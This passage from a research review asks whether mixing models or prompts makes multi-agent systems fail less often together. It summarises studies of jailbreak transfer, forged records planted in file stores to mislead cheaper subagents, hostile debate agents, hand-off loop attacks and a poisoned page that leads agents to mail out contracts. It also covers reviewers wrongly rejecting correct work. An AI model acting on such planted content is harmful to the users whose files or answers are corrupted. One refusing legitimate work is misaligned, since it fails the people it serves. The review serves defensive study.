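There is little direct evidence. One organizer ran both contests, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the prompt-injection contest several times up to August 2026, so the published transfer rates predate the newest models. The rerun set contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, so it can't yield a proper φ between models. Neither contest tested attacks passed from an orchestrator to a subagent, so the transfer rates apply when the subagent reads the planted text itself and may not hold for an order that the orchestrator has restated.

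### Why separately trained models might converge

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different developers make similar errors. The models learn from much of the same public internet, their developers fine-tune them with similar methods based on human feedback, and nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer. Spiro did not test these explanations, but other researchers have tested parts of them, mostly by looking for correlations.

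None of these studies varied the web data while keeping everything else fixed, which would be very expensive. Spiro's only evidence on this point is indirect. On questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' average errors by topic correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). This could mean the models had absorbed human biases from their training text. But the comparison rests on five topics, and the correlation disappeared for later questions, of which there were only 60.

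The evidence on design and fine-tuning is a little better. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more errors. But Goel and colleagues made a preliminary comparison with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to produce different mistakes. They also found a stronger trend toward similar mistakes among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar fine-tuning makes models converge.

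A fourth explanation, which has been tested experimentally, is that developers train some models on the outputs of others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) first compared 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They ran the same 10,329 jailbreaks ten times each on every model. They also measured how similar two models were internally by checking whether harmless requests that one model represented as close together were also close together in the other.

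Jailbreaks that worked reliably on one model were more likely to work on a similar one. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer, so dissimilarity did not guarantee that two models would fail on different attacks.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar through training. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more likely to work on the one it had imitated. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, this is stronger evidence than the correlations that similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer. They tested jailbreaks but not prompt injections, and the models were small compared with today's best.

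Training on another model's outputs could create shared weaknesses even if the outputs contain nothing harmful. Developers do not always disclose what they trained on, so someone who combines models from two companies may be unable to tell whether one learned from the other. Testing both models on the same attacks is a more reliable way to find out how much their weaknesses overlap.

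## When does mixing models make a system weaker?

Models from different developers share some weaknesses but not all. Mixing them protects a system if an attack has to fool every agent, but gives the attacker more chances if fooling any one agent is enough.

### All must fail, or any one is enough

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates both situations with the thirteen root servers at the top of the system that translates internet names into addresses. The service survives as long as one server works, so an attacker has to disable all thirteen to shut it down. But corrupting the data may only require breaking into one server, if the damage can spread to the rest. Engineers call this second case a series system, because the whole fails when any part does.

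In the supplier example, if only the orchestrator reads the poisoned page and only a subagent can send files, the attack has to fool both. If three subagents each read the page and can send files, the attack only has to fool one of them.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of fooling each of three agents. If the agents fail independently, the attack has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three (0.1³) and a 27.1% chance of fooling at least one (1 − 0.9³). If they always fail together, both chances are 10%. Independence therefore makes it less likely that an attack fools every agent but more likely that it fools at least one.

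For two agents the trade-off is exact:

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail)

When diversity lowers the joint miss rate by one percentage point, it therefore raises the chance that at least one agent fails by one point. In the table, the first agent runs on the model from the 90/10 example, which falls for 10% of attacks on average. The other models fail independently of it.

| Second agent | Attack fools both | Attack fools at least one |
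|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Another model with a 10% miss rate | 1% | 19% |
| Another model with a 30% miss rate | 3% | 37% |

The model in the last row is three times as easy to fool as the copy, but it is still the better check unless it misses more than 68% of attacks. This assumes that the models' failures are independent, which the results of prompt injection contests give little reason to expect. In a series system, a weak model hurts security whatever the correlation, because the system can never be safer than the agent that is easiest to fool.

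Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, makes the same point about computer networks. Schneier had co-written a 2003 paper warning that too many computers ran the same software, but later argued that a network of varied components is open to attacks on any of them. Diversity also requires more expertise, and one operating system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff have set up. A developer who adds a second model has two sets of weaknesses to test for.

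### Agents that check one another

The evidence that mixing models helps comes mostly from systems in which agents check or outvote each other. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis, reports attacks on LLM judges using texts that adapted to the defense. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a single small judge, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Part of the improvement could come from members that were individually harder to fool than Gemma. A committee of seven Gemma copies would be the natural comparison for separating that effect from the effect of mixing models.

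In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which one of three agents was told to argue for a wrong answer. The agents answered each question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Among the questions that all the honest agents first answered correctly, the researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up with a wrong answer.

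On hard mathematics questions, this happened 31% of the time when all three agents, including the hostile one, ran on Llama-3.1-70B. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, it happened 6% of the time. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same replacement cut the rate only from 9.1% to 5.4%.

Replacing a Llama agent with a gpt-oss agent changed the group's strength as well as its diversity. Without a hostile agent, the honest agents ended with 42% accuracy in an all-Llama group and 71% in a group with one gpt-oss agent, so the gpt-oss agent may have been better at mathematics. The 31% and 6% rates also describe different agents, since the first covers two Llama agents and the second covers one Llama agent and the gpt-oss agent.

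An agent on another model can also do damage if an attacker controls it. When the gpt-oss agent was the hostile one, the Llama agents' accuracy fell to 22%. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely the newcomer would have to be hostile before adding it stopped paying off:

break-even probability = gain from an honest newcomer / (gain from an honest newcomer + loss from a hostile one)

The paper applies this formula to the share of answer changes that were for the worse. That share was 89% in the all-Llama group, 35% with an honest newcomer and 90% with a hostile one, so the break-even probability that the newcomer is hostile is 98%. The newcomer looks very safe to add only because the share was already so high that a hostile agent could hardly raise it. For final accuracy, which rises 29 points with an honest newcomer and falls 20 with a hostile one, the same formula gives 59%.

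A mixed group also needs an agent that can tell good answers from bad ones. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) models a group in which one agent selects among the others' answers. Diversity helps if the selector's skill is above a threshold and hurts if it is below. An orchestrator that collects reports from subagents acts as a selector, but it often hasn't seen the evidence behind them. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that mixing models did not remove shared blind spots in teams that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed papers.

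### A cheaper model reads the evidence

Wang and Mannby demonstrate most clearly that mixing models can make a system weaker. They used unmodified versions of Claude Code and Codex and asked 180 questions, each with two possible answers. The questions were about fictional events, so no model could know the answers from training, and the agent had to find them in a store of files.

The researchers then planted forged records supporting the wrong answer and left the genuine record in place. In the main test, a careful reader could notice that every forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the catalogue entry that every genuine record had. A question counted as a failure only if the agent answered correctly without the forgery and wrongly with it.

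The researchers ran each question in two main ways. In one, the orchestrator searched the files itself. In the other, it had to send a subagent on a cheaper model and answer from the subagent's report. In Claude Code, Opus 5 delegated to Haiku 4.5, and the researchers enforced this by removing the orchestrator's file tools. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to GPT-5.6-terra. Codex had no setting for removing those tools, so the researchers told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each run.

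The table shows how many of the 180 questions ended in failure. A dash means that the researchers did not run the test.

| Product and type of forgery | Orchestrator reads | Cheaper model reads, no orchestrator | Cheaper subagent reads | Subagent on the orchestrator's model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
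| Claude Code, false correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, false correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated false claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted the false annotation once in 180 questions. Delegating the reading to Haiku 4.5 raised the count to 20. With the combined forgeries, delegating to Haiku raised it from 1 to 75. There were no failures when the subagent was another copy of Opus 5, so in this experiment the same-model system was far safer than the mixed one.

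Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety ends up close to that of its weakest agent. The results for the false annotation fit this conclusion well, since the Claude Code system failed on 20 questions and Haiku alone on 22. The results for the combined forgeries fit less well. The system failed on 75 questions and Haiku alone on 136, so something in the larger system, perhaps the orchestrator's judgment or the brief it wrote, prevented almost half of the failures.

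The system also did not consistently fail on the same questions as Haiku alone. Under the combined forgeries, it failed on 57 of the 136 questions that Haiku alone had failed, almost exactly the 56.7 expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated. Under the false annotation, the overlap was somewhat larger than chance in both products, but the excess was statistically significant only in Codex. Whether an agent failed depended much less on the question than on which model read the files and which forgery was used.

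The claim that strong orchestrators almost never fail on their own also needs qualifying, because it rests on two failures in 1,080 trials from four of the eleven combinations of system and forgery in the main results. Across all eleven, orchestrators that read the files themselves failed in 686 of 2,340 trials. Codex's orchestrator accepted the false correction in 172 of 180 trials with no weaker model involved. Delegation does the most damage when the subagent misses a forgery that the orchestrator would have caught.

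### Is the subagent's weakness the cause?

Delegation could cause errors for reasons unrelated to weak models, for example if details get lost in the subagent's report. To check for this, Wang and Mannby repeated the delegation with no forgeries in the files, and neither product failed any question. The runs in which the subagent was a copy of the orchestrator are also evidence that delegation alone is not the problem.

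They ran further tests in their own simple agent program, where they could control everything. The forgery here was a false claim repeated in several documents. Five systems paired an orchestrator with a weaker subagent, which was gpt-oss-20b, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-5-nano or, in two pairs, GPT-4o-mini. These systems failed in 553 of 900 trials, with between 92 and 148 failures in the 180 trials for each pair. Three systems that used the same strong model for both agents failed in 11 of 540 trials. The orchestrators never failed when they read the documents themselves.

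The comparison between weak and strong subagents is convincing, but the researchers' claim that failures increase steadily as the subagent gets weaker is less well supported. They don't rank the subagents' strength separately, and gpt-oss-20b did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo, a model more than two years older.

The two setups still differ in the question the agent is asked. An agent working alone chooses between two named answers, while a subagent follows the orchestrator's brief, which may ask it to summarise the files. One control gave the subagent the original question word for word, but the researchers could run it only in their own program, because neither product lets an outsider rewrite the brief. Their tables give no separate count for this control.

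The effect carried over to other kinds of documents. In small tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators that did the reading themselves failed in none of 59 trials, while those that delegated it to the weaker model failed in 32 of 60.

### What the orchestrator never sees

The subagent's report can leave out evidence that would have warned the orchestrator. Under the combined forgeries, Opus 5 mentioned the missing catalogue entry in all 180 runs in which it read the files itself, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in 96 of 180 runs. The system failed 22% of the time when the report mentioned the missing entry and 64% of the time when it didn't.

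Lost evidence can't be the whole explanation. A failure rate of 22% is still far above the rate of one in 180 for an orchestrator reading the same record, so the orchestrator made poor use of the warnings it received. Under the false annotation, reports that left out the missing entry were not significantly more likely to lead to failure. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the subagents weren't randomly assigned to include or omit the warning.

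Delegation also reduced checking. With the combined forgeries, the Claude Code orchestrator averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suspect that delegating takes away the occasion to check, but they call this a hypothesis because delegation also changes what the orchestrator looks at. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search could verify a claim.

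The orchestrator also seems more likely to accept a report from a subagent than the same report from a fellow agent. In a further test, models accepted a fabricated report in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 when the same text arrived as a message from a fellow agent. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected every message from a fellow agent but accepted the same content from a subagent.

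### The same error passed up a chain

Wang and Mannby then tested whether a strong model would catch an error that a weaker agent had made. An attacker misled a worker agent, which wrote a report. An aggregator gave the final answer from that report without seeing the attack or the source. The five aggregators were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. Under attack, the worker was fooled in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregators repeated its error in 751 of those. When the aggregators also received the source, they again made no errors in 780 trials, although the worker was still fooled.

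Running the aggregator on a different developer's model made no difference here, because the question concerned an invented fact and no aggregator had any evidence to check the worker's report against. Repeating the worker's answer was therefore reasonable, and the 751 errors don't show that the aggregators had poor judgment or that strong models can't correct weak ones. When the aggregators were given the source, they corrected every error. The same holds for the false e-mail address in the supplier example.

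In Claude Code, an orchestrator told to read the record itself made no errors in 40 trials, and telling a verifier to be skeptical also sharply reduced errors. Access to the evidence would probably protect a same-model system in the same way.

### How far the results apply

The forgeries were built so that careful readers would notice them and careless ones wouldn't. This makes the gap between strong and weak readers as visible as possible, but it gives little evidence of how often real forgeries would fool only weak readers. A stronger reader doesn't help if a forgery has no flaws to notice. A version of the false correction without its two flaws fooled Opus 5 on 175 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and on 173 when it delegated. In Codex, it succeeded on all 180 in both cases.

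The results also vary between runs. When the same question was run twice, the two results disagreed in 13% of 3,652 pairs. Disagreements in both directions largely cancel in a total, so they can't explain the rise from 1 failure to 75, but they do cast doubt on small differences, such as 172 against 180.

The attack planted false facts and did not hijack the agent's orders. In a variant, the planted text contained an explicit instruction, which the agents resisted everywhere the researchers tried it. The false facts also travelled upward, from subagent to orchestrator. In the supplier example, a harmful order travels downward, so the attack has to get past the orchestrator first. A weaker subagent there is a less reliable second check, but it still provides one.

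Context inherited from a parent agent can also mislead weaker subagents. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave subagents their parent's entire conversation, including conclusions the parent had since abandoned. Some smaller models acted on those conclusions even though the evidence in front of them contained the right answer. The study involved no attacker, but a subagent that receives its parent's full conversation also inherits any text an attacker has planted there.

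A strong subagent doesn't guarantee that delegation is harmless. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares one web-browsing agent with a team, keeping the model, tools and tasks the same. Splitting the work created a weakness that the single agent didn't have, because an attacker could try to make agents hand a task back and forth until the system failed. This attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average against teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. But the choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack, detecting it 92% of the time.

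One result from Wang and Mannby makes it doubtful that models can be ranked from strong to weak, as the phrase "weakest agent" implies. They tested 18 models in a simulated setting, once with a forged document and once with a false claim from a fellow agent. Opus 5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one 91% of the time for the document and never for the fellow agent. Haiku 4.5 did so 26% of the time for the document and 28% for the fellow agent. Across all the models, those that resisted one method tended to fall for the other, with a rank correlation of −0.76. An attacker facing a series system of Opus and Haiku could choose whichever method works on one of them.

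### Separating diversity from strength

Every mixed pair that Wang and Mannby tested had a weaker subagent. They never paired Opus 5 with a different model of about the same strength, so their experiments measure the effect of losing strength and leave open the effect of model diversity. The debate experiment has the opposite problem, because the added model was probably stronger than the one it replaced. Builders also tend to change strength and diversity together, for example when they follow Anthropic's advice to control costs by sending tasks to a cheaper model such as Haiku.

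Research on answer quality has run into the same difficulty. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often beats combining answers from different models, particularly when the models vary in quality. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) made a fairer comparison on a logic benchmark, between a mixture and the best single model with the same number of agents. The mixture did better, though neither result involves an attacker.

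A fair security test would start with two models, A and B, that miss about the same share of attacks when tested alone in the same role. It would then compare all four pairings of orchestrator and subagent models (A with A, B with B, A with B, and B with A), using the same prompts, tools, number of agents and access to evidence in each.

Equal miss rates matter because of how the joint rates compare. Let θ_A and θ_B again be the chances that a given attack fools each model. If both agents read the same attack, then

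average joint rate of A with A and B with B − joint rate of A with B = ½ × mean of (θ_A − θ_B)²

The right-hand side can't be negative, so a mixed pair never fails together more often than the two same-model pairs do on average. But it can fail together much more often than the better of them. Suppose every attack fools A 2% of the time and B 30% of the time. Two copies of A fail together on 0.04% of attacks, two copies of B on 9%, and the mixed pair on 0.6%. The mixed pair does better than the average but fails fifteen times as often as two copies of A, even though the models don't differ in which attacks are hard for them. If the models' average miss rates are equal, the gap comes only from different attacks being hard for each model. In a series system the gap is the same size, but the mixed pair fails more often than the same-model average.

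The test has to include both model A orchestrating B and B orchestrating A, because a model that resists planted text may still be easy to fool with a misleading brief.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, because an average hides the differences that diversity depends on. Suppose half of all attacks are forged records and half are planted instructions. Model A misses 2% of the forgeries and 30% of the instructions, model B misses 30% of the forgeries and 2% of the instructions, and failures are independent within each type. Both models miss 16% overall. If an attack must get past both agents, it succeeds 4.5% of the time against two copies of A and 0.6% of the time against A and B. If getting past either agent is enough, it succeeds 27.5% of the time against two copies of A and 31.4% of the time against A and B.

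The test should give attackers the same time and number of attempts against each of the four systems, because attack texts developed against A will make any system containing B look safer than it is. It should also repeat every attack many times, since single runs often disagreed in the file experiments.

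## Do different prompts make copies of one model fail differently?

Copies of one model differ only in their input and random sampling, so a developer using one model throughout the system can still vary each copy's input. This costs far less than adding a second model and avoids having a weaker model review the evidence. It protects the system only if the copy with different input resists attacks that have already fooled the orchestrator.

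### What a developer can change

| Change to the subagent | How it might lower joint failure | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to distrust the orchestrator | It wants stronger reasons before it acts | It has no new information to judge by |
| A different role, such as security reviewer | It looks for different problems | It has no new information to judge by |
| A fresh context | Planted text and the orchestrator's reasoning can't sway it | It also loses the evidence of the trick |
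| The user's original request beside the order | It can see that nobody asked for the act | False facts that fit the request |
| Rephrased material | Attacks that depend on exact wording may stop working | Anything that survives in the meaning |

A warning or a new role changes how a subagent reads its input, while a fresh context, the original request or rephrasing changes the input itself. In the supplier example, a warned subagent might refuse to mail out contracts because the order looks risky, but only a subagent that sees the user's request can tell that the user wanted only a comparison. An ordinary Claude Code subagent already starts with a fresh context, so developers get both the protection and the drawback of one by default.

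How much a new prompt helps depends on which attacks it stops. The 90/10 model falls for a tenth of attacks (the strong ones) 82% of the time and for the rest (the weak ones) 2% of the time. If both agents read the same attack, the subagent refuses 32% of the attacks that get past the orchestrator. A skeptical prompt that halves the subagent's chance of being fooled by each attack raises this to 66%. A prompt that stops every weak attack but doesn't help against the strong ones raises it only to 33%, although it cuts the subagent's overall miss rate from 10% to 8.2%.

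A prompt can also make a subagent refuse more often without improving its judgment. A subagent that refused a third of all orders at random would stop a third of the attacks and a third of the user's legitimate work. A test that contains only attacks can't distinguish random refusal from real detection.

### The skeptical verifier

Wang and Mannby ran a small test of skepticism alongside their experiments with forged records. With no defense, the system gave the attacker's answer to 15 of 40 questions. A verifier told only that the file store might be unreliable reduced this to 1 of 40, and one that required the subagent to quote the original record reduced it to 3 of 40. Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone is enough, since the two verifiers did about equally well (p = 0.63).

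That is a large effect for one line of instruction, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from almost 0 to 13% with the skeptical verifier and from about 2% to 20% with the quoting one, so the test can't show that the two are equally good.

For other comparisons, Wang and Mannby use an exact McNemar test, which looks only at questions whose result changed between two conditions. If they used it here too, the p-value for the skeptical verifier (0.0005) implies that all 15 original failures disappeared and one new one appeared. The p-value for the quoting verifier (0.0018) implies that 13 disappeared, two remained and one new one appeared. So the warning seems to have stopped nearly all the attacks that had succeeded without it.

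Wang and Mannby don't name the product or model they used for this test. The 38% baseline is close to the 42% they measured when Opus 5 in Claude Code delegated to Haiku 4.5 and faced the combined forgeries, so they may have used the same setup here. If so, the two agents ran on different models, and the test shows that a warning can make a reader more careful but not how much it helps when both agents share weights.

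The warning also suited the attack unusually well. It pointed to the file store, where the forgeries were, and every forgery had two visible flaws that a suspicious reader could find. A general warning in a working system would have to cover many kinds of attack, most of which leave no such clues. Wang and Mannby report no runs of the verifiers on clean files, so we don't know how many genuine records the warning would make them reject.

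### A skeptic, an advocate and an expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measured φ between differently prompted copies of one model. For each of 1,950 claims from six datasets, three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a given text supported the claim. One copy was prompted as a skeptic to look for contradictions and gaps, one as an advocate to accept paraphrases and direct inferences, and one as a domain expert to check names, quantities and relations. They first judged separately, then read each other's arguments and judged again.

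| Pair of roles | φ, all datasets pooled | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.52 | 0.29–0.98 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.65 | 0.41–0.87 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.86 | 0.67–0.93 |

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors correlate at φ = 0.52, the second stops 43% of the attacks the first misses. At φ = 0.86, it stops 13%. Giving a copy a skeptical role thus seems to make its errors differ more than changing only its field of expertise does, though on one dataset the skeptic and the advocate made almost identical errors.

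The experiment doesn't include a pair of copies with the same prompt or a pair of different models, so it can't settle how much the roles matter. Ji also doesn't state whether φ comes from the verdicts before or after the copies read each other's arguments. If it comes from the later verdicts, part of the overlap may be due to the copies conforming to each other. The errors include both unsupported claims that a copy accepted and supported claims that it rejected, and rejecting a supported claim corresponds to refusing legitimate work.

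Ji then used an automatic procedure to rewrite the role prompts to correct the panel's mistakes, producing seven alternative sets. On 120 new claims, the panel made 56 errors with the original prompts, and 49 of these remained under every alternative. The best alternative fixed the other seven, all cases in which the panel had declined to decide. The improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of alternatives. All the alternatives were edits of the same three roles, so a more radical change might have done better.

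Of the 49 errors that rewording did not fix, 40 were supported claims that the panel rejected, so most came from too much suspicion.

### What suspicion costs

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted how often reviewers rejected correct solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions, and Flash-Lite had one chance to revise each solution the reviewer rejected.

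| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The copy caught its own model's mistakes more often than gpt-oss caught them, but it also rejected a third of the correct solutions. The gap between a reviewer's rejection rates for wrong and correct solutions is a simple measure of how well it tells them apart. That gap was 51 percentage points for the copy and 54 for gpt-oss. By that measure the two reviewers were about equally discerning, but the copy rejected solutions much more readily.

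Most orders in a working system are harmless, so a high rate of false refusals matters a lot. If one order in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewers' rates carry over, which is a big assumption, then of every 1,000 orders the copy would refuse about 350 legitimate ones and gpt-oss about 20. A developer would probably switch off a subagent that refused a third of its work.

Tanveer's executor limited the damage by mostly ignoring its reviewer. Of the 18 correct solutions that the copy rejected, the executor resubmitted 15 with the same answer and changed the other 3 to wrong answers. When a subagent refuses an order, the damage isn't limited in this way, because the work doesn't get done.

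The comparison has some flaws. Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss's reviews were unreadable, which lowered both of its rejection rates. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have rejected some because earlier steps were cut off. Gpt-oss may also simply be better at mathematics.

### Changing the input

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context improves a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them in four ways. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

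| What the reviewer read | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced it | 27.1% |
| The piece and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better only than the second review in the same session. In the first version of the paper, it also had an advantage over a single same-session review, but that disappeared when Song averaged all the runs and excluded one with doubtful records. The reviewer that could see its own earlier review did worst, which is a reason not to show an orchestrator's conclusions to a subagent that is meant to check them.

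Showing the reviewer the original request didn't help here and may have hurt. But the planted errors were bugs and wrong facts, which a reviewer can usually spot without knowing what the user asked for. In the supplier example, the main clue is the mismatch with the request, so showing the request may help more, though the reviewer could still miss the problem. The critics in the *PlanFlip* experiment saw the user's goal, but those on GPT-4o and Llama still approved nearly every altered plan. A differently worded self-critique on Llama flagged 64% of the altered plans.

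Evidence on rephrasing is thinner. Ye and colleagues found that their harmful requests worked far less often after they rewrote them to remove the style of a model's own reasoning, so a subagent that reads a plain paraphrase of outside material could escape attacks of that type. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried a milder change, reordering passages without rewording them. A small model judged 300 claims on fixed evidence and got 186 right. When they ran it five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority verdict, it got 196 right.

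Pavlíček and colleagues also had copies of the small model argue for and against each claim while another copy audited the quotations they offered. Letting the debate's outcome overrule the single judge gave 195 correct verdicts at a similar cost to the vote. On this task, dividing the work into roles did no better than repetition.

### Prompt against model

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, each using three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts per combination produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three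 basic tests.

Each pair of programs received a z-score like Knight and Leveson's, based on the number of tests that both failed, where 0 means independence. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

Two programs written from the same prompt had almost the same overlap in failures as two written from different prompts, with a gap of 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models was 0.36 standard deviations, and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the model reduced the overlap about ten times as much as changing the prompt, but programs by different models still failed together far more often than chance predicts.

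Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much a majority vote among several programs improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompts | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
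| Different models | 44% | 44% |

The same-model figures are the closest match to an orchestrator and subagents running on one model. Those groups apparently didn't share a prompt or language, so most of them would already have mixed prompts, yet they achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. The strength of the individual models also mattered. The best pair of models reached 97% reliability, slightly below the 98% that its stronger member, gpt-oss-120b, reached alone.

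The three prompts may have made so little difference because they all asked for the same thing, and none gave the model new information or told it to doubt anything. *PlanFlip*'s checks asked for quite different judgments, and their results varied much more on the same weights.

An experiment in software testing found the opposite pattern. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), models wrote tests meant to make two applications fail. The comparison used the Jaccard similarity of two sets of triggered failures, which is the number of failures in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.16 and 0.19 on the two applications for one model under different prompts, and was 0.34 and 0.36 for different models under one prompt. The failures overlapped about half as much when the prompt changed as when the model changed.

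The prompts in that experiment differed in substance, and some included worked examples or rules about the kinds of failure to look for. One highly structured prompt led every model to trigger exactly the same failures. A prompt that tells a copy where to look changes what it finds, just as Anthropic's copies found different security flaws when they searched different parts of the code. This is a promising way to divide up a search, but it is less clearly useful as a defense, because a subagent's developer doesn't know in advance where an attack will be.

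In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song later compared changing a reviewer's context with changing its model, using the same 30 pieces and the earlier Opus reviews. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus shared 52% of their correct findings. A fresh-session review and a same-session review shared 60%, so changing the context did not make the findings more varied. The overlap was 46% between Opus and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

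One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Opus reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. An automatic matcher decided which errors counted as found, and Song did not check its accuracy by hand. The Opus records also can't be checked against the model's raw output.

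*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports mixed results from five small open-weight models that judged which of two answers was better. Each model worked under two prompts, one asking it to compare the answers directly and the other asking it to score each from 1 to 5. The researchers predicted that judges with the same prompt style would make more similar errors than judges with different styles, but the difference was zero on one dataset and −0.03 on another.

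They had predicted the same for judges from one model family. Each family had only one model in the group, so the comparison is presumably between one model under two prompts and two different models. The errors of one model under two prompts were less correlated than those of different models by 0.08 on the first dataset, but more correlated by 0.19 on the second. On some tasks, changing the prompt can therefore reduce the correlation between errors as much as changing the model, at least for small models that are right less than two-thirds of the time.

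Using models from different developers doesn't always make their errors more independent either. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pavlíček and colleagues found that an auditor from another model family was no more independent of the judge than one from the judge's own family.

No experiment covered here tests all four combinations of same or different prompts and same or different models under attack. The results on ordinary errors suggest that rewording a request does little to make copies of one model fail differently, that assigning a skeptical role does somewhat more, and that adding new information can do a lot. Only a few of the tests involved an attacker, including those of Wang and Mannby's verifier and the *PlanFlip* checks.

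### What developers teach their models about other agents

A subagent's default attitude to its orchestrator comes from training, which every copy shares. Anthropic describes the attitude it wants in its constitution for Claude. The version it published in January 2026 lists several ways Claude differs from a human professional. One is that copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

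Under its constitution, Claude should treat other agents, including copies of itself, roughly as colleagues, with reasonable good faith and some guardedness. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user toward its subagents, the roles that businesses and people normally have toward Claude. It should treat what the subagents send back as information, not instructions.

Under this guidance, the subagent in the supplier example should be alert to a misled colleague, but the order comes from a party it normally obeys. Claude should refuse a clearly harmful order from any source, even an operator. But an order to send some files to a supplier doesn't look clearly harmful to an agent that has never seen the user's request.

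OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models' behavior, ranks instructions by source and by default gives no authority to instructions inside tool outputs. When a subagent's report reaches the orchestrator as a tool output, this rule protects the orchestrator from a misled subagent. It helps less when the orchestrator has been misled and its order reaches the subagent as a task.

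Guidance of this kind can make every copy more careful, which lowers the miss rate of both agents, but it can't make the copies differ because they all receive the same guidance.

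## Which checks fail independently of the model?

Changing the prompt or the model still leaves a language model doing the checking, but a check can also use ordinary software instead. In the supplier example, a few lines of code could compare the outside address with a list of approved recipients and stop the upload if the address isn't on it. The wording of the poisoned page couldn't affect this check, because the code never interprets the page. The block wouldn't count as a refusal in P(R | O), but it would work even when the attack has fooled both agents.

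### Fixed rules beside LLM judges

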